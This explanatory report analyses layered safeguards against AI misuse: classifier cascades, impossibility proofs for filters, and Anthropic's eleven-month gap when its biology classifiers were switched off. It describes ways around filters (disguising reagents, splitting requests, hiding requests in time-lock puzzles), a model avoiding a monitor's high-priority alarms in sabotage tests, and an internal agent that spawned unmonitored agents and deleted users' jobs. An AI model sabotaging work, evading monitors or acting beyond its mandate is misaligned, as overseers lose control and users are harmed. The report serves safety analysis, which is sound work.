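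The costly classifier does not have the final word on what the probe escalates. The system combines the two raw scores, before their conversion to probabilities:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Suppose the system blocks anything with a combined score above 0. If the probe gives an exchange a score of 4 and the classifier gives it −2, the combined score is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, and the system blocks an answer that the classifier alone would have let through. Unlike the simple kind, this cascade can therefore catch harm that the classifier misses, but it still lets through anything that the probe doesn't escalate.

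The system refused 0.05% of exchanges, or about one in 110 of those the probe escalated. Layering did not reduce refusals here, since the single exchange classifier had refused only 0.038% and the earlier cascade 0.036%, though they guarded a different model at a different time. The newer system clearly used less compute, but the attack tests described earlier were too small to show whether it is also harder to break.

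### Do a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes?

Cunningham and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers on the same earlier attacks, and at the same refusal rate, that they had used to test the probe alone. The probe and the larger text classifier together let through fewer attacks than any other system tested, and far fewer than either one alone. Combining the larger text classifier with a smaller one helped only modestly, although this pair takes more compute to run than the pair with the probe.

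To find out why, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two classifiers order the same exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe and the larger text classifier agreed less than the two text classifiers did, which fits with the better results from combining them. The probe uses the guarded model's own activations, while each text classifier has to derive the meaning of the exchange from the text.

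However, lower agreement between scores is only indirect evidence that two classifiers' misses are independent. They can rank the obvious cases differently and still both fail on the hardest ones. The fall in successful attacks is more direct evidence, but the researchers chose each pair's weights to minimise successful attacks on the same exchanges they used for the comparison, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. This probably matters little for the pair that includes the probe, because equal weights did almost as well.

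The classifiers also share a source of error that such a comparison may not expose. All of them were trained on data generated with the same method and kind of constitution, and the probe's training labels came from another Constitutional Classifier. If the constitution omits a dangerous technique, both layers may classify it as harmless. As with the probe alone, nobody had designed these attacks to defeat the combination.

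### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's biology safeguards also use a cascade, but the first classifier has a different task from Anthropic's, which screens for attempts to get forbidden help. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first classifier is a fast one that determines whether the content concerns biology at all. If it does, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it.

A topic filter has an easier job than the more compute-intensive classifier that checks what it flags. It can flag harmless material, such as biology homework, because a flag only leads to another check, and its designers don't have to anticipate each new way of phrasing a dangerous request. It is vulnerable to attacks that hide the subject. For example, if a user replaces the names of reagents with those of food flavourings, the conversation might never reach the second classifier.

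The model's training to refuse harmful requests forms another layer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of this layer with the classifiers switched off. On a fixed set of high-risk biology prompts, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. Attacker models had written these prompts to break earlier OpenAI models, so the lower figure is weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves in ordinary use. But against these attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended almost entirely on the classifiers for protection.

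SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a similar gap in a later model. With the biological classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, presumably the checks that suppliers run on orders for genetic material. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in this test even without the classifiers.

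The outer layer had compensated for the inner layer's failure, as a second layer should. But a test of the complete system alone would have found nothing wrong, even though only one layer was working for these requests. Testers therefore need to check each layer with the others switched off, as well as the complete system.

### What a block cannot do

A block acts on one exchange and has to happen before the user has read the answer, while a review of the whole account can use evidence from many conversations and take hours or days. OpenAI describes automated systems for its GPT-5.6 models that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would reveal. This addresses users who split a dangerous task into innocent questions and ask them separately. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk,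 so evidence from one conversation can affect what the model refuses in the next.

Account review also makes retrying more expensive. If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success and the operator closes an account at its tenth refusal, the chance of a success before then is only

$$1-(1-0.014)^{10} \approx 13\%.$$

The attacker can open another account, so this protection depends on how well the operator can recognise a returning user. Identity checks help. OpenAI already requires some form of verification from people who want its more advanced help with cybersecurity.

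Several flags together can also be much more reliable than one. Filter A in the earlier example caught 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly blocked 0.05% of harmless ones. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker who sends only harmful requests. If an account has sent one request and the filter flagged it, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about 2%. If it has sent two and the filter flagged both, the chance rises to 97%, assuming false flags are independent.

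For many users, false flags won't be independent of each other. A microbiologist whose everyday questions resemble dangerous ones will be flagged week after week, and a rule that only counts flags would close the account. A human reviewer can recognise what the questions have in common and ask for proof of the person's work before deciding.

Delayed detection happens after the user has the answer, so its value depends on how soon the user can act on that answer. A stolen password may be useful within minutes, but building a weapon usually requires materials, equipment and many further steps, which leaves time to close the account or alert the authorities. An operator that keeps its logs can also search them after learning of a new jailbreak, find out who has already used it, and retrain the classifier on what it finds. This requires storing private conversations and letting software or staff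 read them, and it is impossible when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

The same kind of monitoring can also guard against an untrustworthy model. OpenAI runs a monitor on GPT-6 Astra whenever the model uses tools, and in the internal version, serious alarms page staff who can stop the work. In tests of the smaller GPT-6 Sol, a monitor built for one sabotage task and given the model's full record of reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's production monitor also ranks problems by urgency, and only those with the highest priority page the security team. GPT-6 Sol sometimes avoided that priority. Like any cascade, this one fails if an alarm doesn't reach the people who can respond, even when the monitor detects the sabotage.

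## Can a filter be guaranteed to catch harmful output?

A useful guarantee must limit false accepts and false rejects together, because a filter could catch all harmful output simply by blocking every answer. Attack tests can't provide this guarantee, since they show only the failures that particular testers found. Theorists have looked for proofs instead, but most of their results are discouraging.

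Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove one result about filters on prompts and another about filters on outputs. They require a filter to accept nearly all prompts from an innocent source, such as a program that imitates ordinary users, which rules out a filter that blocks everything. They assume the model is powerful and untrusted. The filter's builders can try prompts on the model and study its answers, but the filter has no access to the model's internals.

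### Prompts that no fast filter can tell apart

Two sources of text are computationally indistinguishable if no program running within a given time limit can identify a text's source noticeably better than by guessing. The texts may still differ, and a program with unlimited time might be able to tell them apart. The standard example is encryption, where a well-encrypted message looks like random digits to anyone without the key.

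Suppose an attacker's prompts are indistinguishable from innocent ones for every filter that is fast enough to use. The filter must then block both kinds at almost the same rate. If $\delta$ is the largest difference it can achieve,

$$P_{fa} \geq 1 - P_{fr} - \delta.$$

When $\delta$ is negligible, a filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of innocent prompts lets through about 99.9% of these harmful prompts. To catch half of the harmful prompts, it would have to block about half of the innocent ones too. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because at every setting the filter does no better than blocking prompts at random.

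Ball and colleagues construct such prompts with a time-lock puzzle, which seals a message so that sealing is quick and opening is slow. Their puzzle uses repeated squaring. Its maker multiplies two secret primes to get $n$, picks a number $r$, and needs the result of squaring $r$ a total of $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ at each step:

$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

With the toy primes 7 and 11, $n$ is 77. Starting from 2, ten squarings modulo 77 give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows the primes can instead compute (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, note that $2^{10}$ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and get $2^4$ = 16 directly. This shortcut is still fast with very large primes and a huge number of squarings. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the previous result.

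The attacker knows the shortcut, so they can use $s$ as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The encrypted request looks random, and the attacker can hide it in the choice of wording because people can word the same thought in many ways. The model in the proof recovers the encrypted request, takes the time needed to solve the puzzle, and carries out the request. A much faster filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and it can't detect the puzzle without solving it.

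The theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is an attacker and a model for which every significantly faster filter fails in this way. The model behaves exactly like an ordinary one on almost all innocent prompts, so testing it with everyday questions would not expose the problem.

The result depends on the puzzle being as slow to open as cryptographers believe. Nobody has proved that it is, though Ball and colleagues cite decades of practical experience. Quantum algorithms would break this puzzle, and it is not yet known whether the proof can be adapted to newer puzzles that might resist them. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that need weaker assumptions and defeat much slower filters. In those versions, the model works with the attacker, and either they share a secret key or the model has a public key that the attacker uses.

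### Outputs that no filter can tell apart

In the prompt theorem, the harmful answer is in plain language, so an output classifier could still catch it. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025), a follow-up on deployed prompt filters, concludes that they can't be the only defence and favours preventing harmful output.

Ball and colleagues prove in their second theorem that for every model, there is another of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no efficient output filter can tell them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

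The proof again hides the harmful content in a puzzle, but this time any practical filter would take far too long to solve it. The second model can write the puzzle because it has the shortcut. The proof defines an output as harmful if the message hidden in it is harmful, and no program has to apply this definition. Ball and colleagues interpret it as the world determining how much harm an output does.

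The proof needs such an odd standard because whether a text is harmful depends on what people can do with it. In voice security, the label depends on where the recording came from, so a synthetic voice would still be synthetic even if nobody could tell it from a human one. But text that nobody could tell from harmless text would normally be harmless, so the proof has to rely on harm that no efficient reader can find.

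Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their concern is harder cases, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. Weapons instructions seem closer to the easy cases, because a novice has to be able to follow them. Once they are in plain language, a competent classifier has something to recognise.

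### Do the theorems apply to real models?

Both theorems prove that certain models exist. They rule out a filter that works for every possible model and every standard of harm, but they don't show that any chatbot now in use can defeat its filters. The summary of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) states that filtered systems can never be completely safe. That is true if "completely safe" means secure against every conceivable model, but a reader could easily take it as a finding about existing ones.

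The formal version of the prompt theorem also covers fewer filters than a reader might expect from "significantly faster". If the model spends about $t$ steps on the puzzle, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than $t^{\varepsilon}$, for some unspecified $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were one half and $t$ were a trillion, the theorem would cover filters that take far fewer than a million steps. It does not cover a filter that always uses a tenth of the model's time, however large $t$ becomes.

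Ball and colleagues doubt that slower filters are worth having. They argue that if a filter is as powerful as the model, its owner could use it in place of the model, and would also have to make sure the filter was aligned. The first point seems hasty, because a classifier only has to produce a score, and recognising a dangerous answer can be much easier than writing a good one. The second point is more serious when the model is untrusted and the classifier is a fine-tuned copy of a similar model, since both might have the same fault.

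They also defend the use of contrived models by pointing out that weaknesses in cryptography that first looked artificial have repeatedly turned into real attacks. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. People had regarded the flaw as a theoretical edge case until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. They add that some language models already behave differently in training than outside it, but acknowledge that this isn't the behaviour in their proofs.

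The Ethereum case is a good reason to take theoretical weaknesses seriously, but it doesn't show how often they become practical. The vulnerable contracts were also already in use, whereas somebody would have to build a model that searches its prompts for sealed instructions, or training would have to produce one by accident. A company guarding a model it trained itself has little reason to expect this, but a customer who rents a model from a developer they don't trust has more, because the developer could have added the mechanism on purpose. Models might also evade a monitor of their own accord. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

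*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) looks for a limit in real models. It assumes that safety training usually makes harmful answers less likely without making them impossible. The experiments put filters around several language models and gave the filters more and more queries to work with. The rate of harmful output fell at first but levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. This is weak evidence of a real floor, because the experiments used a list of keywords to identify harmful outputs. Such a list can count a refusal as harmful if it names the forbidden subject, and better filtering wouldn't remove that error.

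### What access to the model's internals changes

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't provide safety, and that a system's judgement has to be part of its intelligence. Their proofs leave room for a check inside the model. To obey a request hidden in a puzzle, the model has to solve the puzzle first, so the request must exist in readable form somewhere in the model's computation. A probe on the activations could in principle detect it there without having to solve the puzzle itself.

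That removes the obstacle in the prompt theorem but doesn't guarantee that a probe will catch harmful output, because the probe must still learn from examples to recognise what it reads. The output theorem is harder to get around this way, although a model that deliberately hides harmful content must represent that content while hiding it.

Inspecting a model may not reveal everything it can do, either. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes research on backdoors, hidden pieces of code that give the holder of a secret key abilities they shouldn't have. Computer scientists have shown how to give neural networks backdoors that are as hard to find as modern encryption is to break. Their proofs mostly concern relatively simple models, so they don't show whether anyone could hide such a backdoor in a large language model.

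### Harm in a private code

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes an older argument that needs no cryptographic assumption. The argument concerns filters that block text for its meaning rather than for particular words.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with computer code, whose harmfulness depends on what it does when it runs. According to Rice's theorem, from 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This rules out a filter that makes neither kind of error on any program, but a cautious filter could still reject whatever it can't verify, which would mean more false rejects. They also concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, though the long struggle to detect malware suggests that the practical problem is hard too.

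The main theorem of Glukhov and colleagues covers texts of limited length. Suppose a model can produce only four texts, of which A and B are harmless and C and D are harmful. A user tells the model to write A in place of C. A filter that receives only A can't distinguish the harmless text from the code for C. Glukhov and colleagues require a filter to treat a coded harmful text as harmful if the recipient can decode it. Because the recipient might know any code, the filter has to block A and, for the same reason, B. The only consistent policies are therefore to permit everything or nothing.

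This proof assumes that a code is in use when one is only possible. A filter based on likelihood would let A through, because A has its ordinary meaning for nearly everyone who receives it. The filter would make some false accepts, but letting A through may still be the right decision under the cost weights discussed earlier.

The user also has to explain the code to the model, usually in the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't apply to checks that consider both the prompt and the output. An exchange classifier is one such check, and the "food flavorings" attack shows why it helps. It helps less if the classifier can't follow the instructions in the prompt, for instance because they describe a long computation that the model carries out and the classifier doesn't.

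The theorem also assumes that the model applies the code without mistakes. In 2023, models often failed at such tasks unless they could run programs. Even under the more recent attacks that Anthropic measured, Claude Opus 4 lost much of its ability to answer science questions. These limitations offer protection, but it will shrink as models get better at working in code.

### Harm in the combination of harmless answers

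Suppose a newspaper has promised not to identify a witness. On Monday it prints her street, on Tuesday her age and on Wednesday her occupation. No single article identifies her, but a neighbour who reads all three knows who she is. An editor who checks each article without a record of the others would approve all three.

Glukhov and colleagues argue that a user can get a harmful result past a language model's filter by asking for parts of it in separate conversations, even if the classifier labels every exchange correctly. Even if the filter permitted only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", a user could in theory have the model spell out a forbidden text one binary digit per conversation. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight digits per character, would take 24,000 conversations.

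An important limit on this argument is that the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Any text can be assembled from the letters of the alphabet, but a model that supplies letters doesn't help someone who doesn't already know the text. Someone with a lot of relevant training may know the parts and how to combine them, but a novice often won't unless the model also explains the structure. If a software tool combines the outputs automatically, the user may not need to understand the structure at all.

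Four of the same researchers returned to the problem with a way to measure it. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, ask how much a series of answers improves someone's knowledge of a forbidden fact, whether or not any single answer is harmful. If the person gives the correct answer a probability of $p_0$ beforehand and $p_1$ afterwards, the leakage is

$$p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

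Raising a person's confidence in an answer from 0.1 to 0.9 leaks 1.98 units. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.009 is also a ninefold increase, but it leaks only 0.02, because the person still has almost no idea of the answer. In an experiment with questions on hazardous biology and chemistry, series of harmless-looking questions leaked more on average than a standard jailbreak method and triggered the filters less often. The difference was statistically clear in three of four comparisons.

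This measure makes a guarantee possible. If no single answer leaks more than $\varepsilon$ on average, then $k$ answers leak at most $k\varepsilon$ in total, plus an allowance for answers that depend on one another. One defence meets the limit of $\varepsilon$ per answer by returning the model's answer with a certain probability and otherwise returning nothing. That probability is $\varepsilon$ divided by the leakage of the most revealing answer anyone could obtain.

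Such a limit can severely restrict what the model answers. If the most revealing answer leaks 1 unit and the developer wants to limit total leakage to 0.5 over 100 questions, each answer may leak 0.005 on average, ignoring the allowance for dependence, so the model can answer only one question in 200. Glukhov and colleagues prove that every defence with such a limit must be somewhat less useful to people whose legitimate questions are close to forbidden ones. It need not be less useful for questions far from anything forbidden, which is another argument for narrow rules like those of the Constitutional Classifiers.

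The guarantee also depends on knowing $k$, which a user can multiply by opening more accounts. Privacy research developed similarly. Researchers first removed names from published data, then found that a few remaining details could together identify people, and eventually turned to differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any release can reveal about one person.

### The guarantees that are available

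The other guarantees available for a trained classifier concern its average error. As with the 3,000 error-free trials discussed earlier, a developer can test a filter on independent examples and state, with 95% confidence, that it misses no more than 0.1% of harmful items from the same population. The filter may still miss the worst item in that population every time.

A short calculation shows how quickly the promise weakens when an opponent chooses the items. Let $D(x)$ be the share of item $x$ in the test population, $Q(x)$ its share in what the opponent sends, and $m(x)$ the chance that the filter misses it. If the opponent never sends any item more than $c$ times as often as it occurs in the test population, then

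$$\sum_x Q(x)\,m(x) \;\leq\; c\sum_x D(x)\,m(x).$$

If a filter misses 0.1% of items on average, an opponent who can make any type of item at most $c = 10$ times as common as it was in the test gets at most 1% of items through. But an opponent who sends only one trick, which made up a thousandth of the test items, has $c = 1{,}000$. The upper limit is then 100%, which guarantees nothing. No value of $c$ is large enough to cover a trick that didn't occur in the test. Distribution-free control of false accepts has the same weakness because it also assumes that items arrive at random. A monitor for shifts in the traffic won't detect harmful inputs that score like harmless ones.

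A developer can make a fairly dependable promise about how often a filter will produce false rejects in normal use, because nobody selects ordinary users' questions to make the filter fail. A promise about how often it will stop attackers stops being reliable, because attackers look for inputs that get past it.

A guarantee that holds against any opponent is possible if the system may return only outputs that someone has approved in advance. For example, a bank's chatbot could choose among 200 prepared replies, and checking that a reply is on the list takes no judgement. Glukhov and colleagues note that the provider would still have to consider what users could do by combining replies. This restriction turns the model into a large lookup table, which may be enough for questions about a bank's opening hours but not for most of what people want from a language model.

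For systems that have to write freely, NIST describes a proof, based on the same logic as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every prompt an adaptive attacker could devise. NIST recommends that developers keep monitoring and updating their guardrails. An updated filter is fixed until the next update, so the proof applies to it as well, but updating can still reduce the harm by shortening the time an attacker has to use each weakness.

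## What has happened where institutions relied on these checks?

No proof guarantees that these checks work, and they will sometimes fail, so an institution has to decide how much to rely on them. NIST has decided that a voice shouldn't count as evidence of identity in US government systems, however good the software that checks it. Anthropic relies much more on its classifiers and sells the general public a model that it would not offer so widely without them.

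### Voice under NIST's identity rules

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) cover people who use US government information systems over a network. The section *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* prohibits speaker verification: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." The guidelines use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

The sentence appears in the rules on presentation attacks, in which someone presents an imitation, such as a mask or a recording, to a sensor. A face recogniser must include a detector for these attacks, and a fingerprint or iris reader should. Speech researchers call such a detector a countermeasure. NIST could have required one for voice too, with a maximum error rate, but it excluded voice altogether.

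The Electronic Privacy Information Center warned NIST in 2023 that generative AI was making faces and voices easier to spoof. It wanted agencies to replace remote biometric checks with checks on the user's device, and to offer in-person or live help from staff. NIST's final guidelines still allow face recognition under certain conditions.

Under those conditions, a service may use a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret, and must always offer an alternative that needs no biometric. The cap of one false match in 10,000 applies to each demographic group separately. Because the system must use one threshold for everybody, that threshold has to be strict enough for the group whose members are easiest to confuse. The 5% limit on false rejects is only a recommendation, since a genuine user can often try again or use another method.

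The cap on false matches doesn't cover deliberate imitations. For those, NIST recommends that tests show an acceptance rate below 7%, which could be almost 700 times the cap. NIST also lets a system with good attack detection allow ten failures in a row before it imposes a delay of at least 30 seconds per attempt, and requires it to disable the biometric after at most 100 failures. A stranger who used all 100 attempts would have about a 1% chance of a match. An attacker whose imitations each had an independent 7% chance would have a 52% chance of success within ten attempts and near certainty within 100. The attacker would still need the physical authenticator, which is a good reason never to use the biometric alone.

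The leading countermeasures from ASVspoof 5 might have struggled to meet even NIST's 7% figure. Their equal error rates were below 7% on the challenge's own recordings, but stayed below it in only one of 20 tests on unfamiliar data. These rates aren't directly comparable with NIST's figure, which counts imitations that get past the whole system, and an operator could accept fewer fakes by rejecting more customers. Still, a voice system could pass a test at 7% and have an error rate several times higher once a new synthesiser came out.

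A telephone bank would also have trouble following other parts of the guidelines. NIST recommends comparing biometrics on the user's device, because a central system is more exposed to large-scale attacks. It also recommends that the service check the integrity of the sensor. A bank that takes a call has to compare the voices centrally and has no control over the caller's microphone. The caller may not be using a microphone at all, since software can feed synthetic speech straight into the line, which is known as an injection attack.

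NIST bans voice authentication outright, but it allows login codes sent over the telephone network, another weak method, as a "restricted" option. An organisation may use these codes if it assesses and accepts the risk, warns users, offers an alternative and plans for having to stop using them. NIST could have put voice in the same class, so the ban suggests that it did not think warnings and alternatives would be enough.

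The guidelines are written for government systems and don't forbid a private bank to recognise its customers by voice, but they may still influence companies through certification. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that in July 2026 the Kantara Initiative published criteria for certifying services against the new authentication rules. A company that wants that certificate presumably can't use voice comparison.

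### Eleven months with the classifiers off

Even a good classifier gives no protection on traffic it doesn't check. Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms for eleven months. On these platforms, paid contractors talk to models and rate their answers, and developers use the ratings in training.

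Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for contractors from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even the lower tier of attacker that Anthropic plans for. In a footnote, Anthropic judged that an attacker could probably have found a job at one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

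The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Later review is supposed to catch what real-time blocking misses, but one setting controlled both layers, so they failed together on every exchange. If logging had stayed on, someone might have noticed flagged conversations that the system had not blocked.

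A gap of this kind can easily matter more than the classifier's own errors. Suppose a share $u$ of harmful requests arrives by a route with no classifier, and the classifier misses a share $m$ of the rest. The share that gets through is

$$u+(1-u)\,m.$$

If the classifier has a miss rate of 5%, an open route that carries 1% of harmful requests raises the total miss rate to about 6%, and one that carries 10% raises it to 14.5%. An attacker who knows about the route will send everything through it, so $u$ is 1 and improving the classifier makes no difference.

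The tests described earlier could not have revealed the problem. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme attacked systems on which the classifiers were running. Cunningham and colleagues measured their system's flag rate in the middle of the gap, but on production traffic. A much simpler test would probably have found the gap within a day. It would send a request that the classifier is known to block, using every route in turn, and raise an alarm if an answer came back.

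#### What the review found

Anthropic went back to the raw transcripts and had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message the contractors had sent for harmful biological content. Constantin reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming and 62 did not. According to a news report carried by the trading platform Webull, Anthropic fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse.

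The review was itself a classifier with an unknown rate of false accepts. Unlike a real-time filter, it could take its time and flag generously without inconveniencing users. But if it judged the contractors' messages without the model's replies, it could have missed disguised requests, the weakness that exchange classifiers are meant to fix. Anthropic could estimate how many harmful conversations the review missed by comparing the number the red-teamers were known to have held with the number of those that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged.

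The result also gives a rare hint about the base rate. Even if all 62 unexplained transcripts were real attempts, that would be only one per 2.1 million exchanges. The rate assumed in earlier examples, one harmful exchange in 100,000, would have produced about 1,330 in the same 133 million exchanges. The comparison is rough, because contractors are not typical users and a transcript can hold several exchanges. Still, it suggests that the absence of known misuse is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because with so few people trying, eleven months without a filter could pass without an attack.

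Because of the gap, Anthropic revised its earlier rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes the revision as a quiet retroactive downgrade of the company's safety verdict, though the risk stayed within the band that Anthropic calls "low".

#### Other routes around a check

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same document, agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is the likelihood of other, similar mistakes. If someone reported getting past the classifiers, Mowshowitz would think it quite likely that they had gone around them rather than found a jailbreak. Anthropic's report contains one such case. A few contractors obtained an access key for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and very capable model, and could hold unrestricted conversations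 with it. This time Anthropic had logs to examine, and it judged the risk to be low.

Mowshowitz also describes failures of other safety checks that people at Anthropic believed were working. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data were misconfigured, and for several generations of models nobody noticed that the transcripts were getting through. In another case, an employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which also ran unmonitored. People found out because it deleted other users' jobs, apparently by accident. Neither case involves an output classifier, but in both the check was not operating and no error message appeared.

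Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It had also extended its delayed monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

A company needs some way to turn a classifier off. Anthropic's safeguards plan exempts some users from classifier restrictions on model output, and its red-teamers need to see what a model does without the classifiers. Each exemption requires a way to switch the classifier off, which someone can apply to the wrong traffic by mistake. An exemption that expires after a month unless renewed would limit how long such a mistake could last.

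### Blocking almost all of biology

Anthropic released its first Mythos-class model to the general public on 9 June 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic's system card describes two configurations of the same model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The public product therefore depends on these safeguards to keep users from accessing abilities that the underlying model has.

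At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains that this was deliberate. The company's tests had indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Training a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and a broad one let people use the model for everything else in the meantime. Anthropic expected the blocks to frustrate legitimate users.

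Harmless and harmful requests are unusually hard to separate in this field. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose developers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. An attacker can present a dangerous task as research of this kind, and a classifier that has only the text may be unable to distinguish the two.

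#### A fallback instead of a refusal

When a classifier fires, the system sends the request to a less capable model, which by August was Claude Opus 5. If the weaker model's answer is worth 80% as much to an innocent user as the stronger model's, a false reject does only a fifth as much harm as refusing to answer. A lower threshold then makes sense. In the earlier weapons example, the evidence required before the filter should act falls from about 1,000 to 1 to about 200 to 1.

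The value of the fallback depends on the user. Someone who wants a blood test explained may not notice the difference, but for a drug developer who needs abilities that only Fable 5 has, the fallback is little better than a refusal. The average loss of usefulness can therefore be low while most of it falls on a small group of specialists.

Users can also see when the fallback happens. A biologist can then take the question elsewhere, but an attacker learns which wording failed and can try another. Switching models silently would give attackers less feedback, but honest users might mistake a weaker answer for the best the model could give. Visible blocks also lead to complaints that help developers find false rejects. A developer who makes the fallback visible therefore needs a classifier that can withstand repeated attempts.

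After launch, Anthropic changed the safeguards on using Fable 5 to develop frontier language models, as well as those on biology. According to a revision note in Anthropic's system card, the safeguards on developing frontier models are "no longer different in nature" from Fable 5's other safeguards.

#### How Anthropic estimates the cost of a false accept

The decision to block so much rests on an extremely uncertain estimate of harm. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the Risk Report, Anthropic estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to develop a new kind of biological weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying these gives a chance of between one in 200,000 and one in 500 for each group. For all groups together, the estimates run from one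 in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade.

The highest combined estimate is 400 times the lowest, so the range could justify either a filter that blocks only blatant requests or one that blocks most biology requests.

Mowshowitz thinks even the top of the range may be too low. The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on how much help AI provides, which is itself in question, and the estimate for accidental release seems too small given the history of such accidents. Treating one in 50 as a high estimate also ignores the chance that the threat model itself is wrong. Mowshowitz still accepts Anthropic's overall rating of "low, but not negligible" as reasonable for now, because very few people want to carry out such an attack and those who do face many obstacles.

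Anthropic and Mowshowitz also disagree about how much a single conversation can help an attacker. Anthropic expects sustained use to raise the risk more than a one-off exchange, which makes the contractors' open-ended access more worrying than a single leaked answer. Mowshowitz replies that an attacker may be stuck on one step, and that one conversation could be enough to get past it.

#### The August update

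Anthropic narrowed the classifier by rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

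If the new classifier still catches everything it should, at least 85 of every 100 fallbacks under the old one were unnecessary by Anthropic's later rules. That isn't surprising, because the old classifier blocked nearly the whole subject. Anthropic deliberately keeps a safety margin, so the new classifier still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless but close to dangerous ones.

The 85% figure does not account for false accepts. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no false-accept rate from before or after the change. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better discrimination and how much from letting more requests through. A rewritten constitution can also change which requests count as errors, in which case the old and new error rates would not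 measure the same thing.

Anthropic is trying to use evidence about the person as well as the text for professionals. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives people in the field access to several Claude models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. If verification made harmful requests ten times rarer among these users than among the public, Anthropic could set the classifier to require about ten times as much evidence before blocking. The benefit depends on how good the vetting is. The vendors screened contractors poorly, and an attacker who passes a weak identity check gets the more permissive classifier.

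### Holding back new models

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", so it paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back some launches. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and Johnson (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

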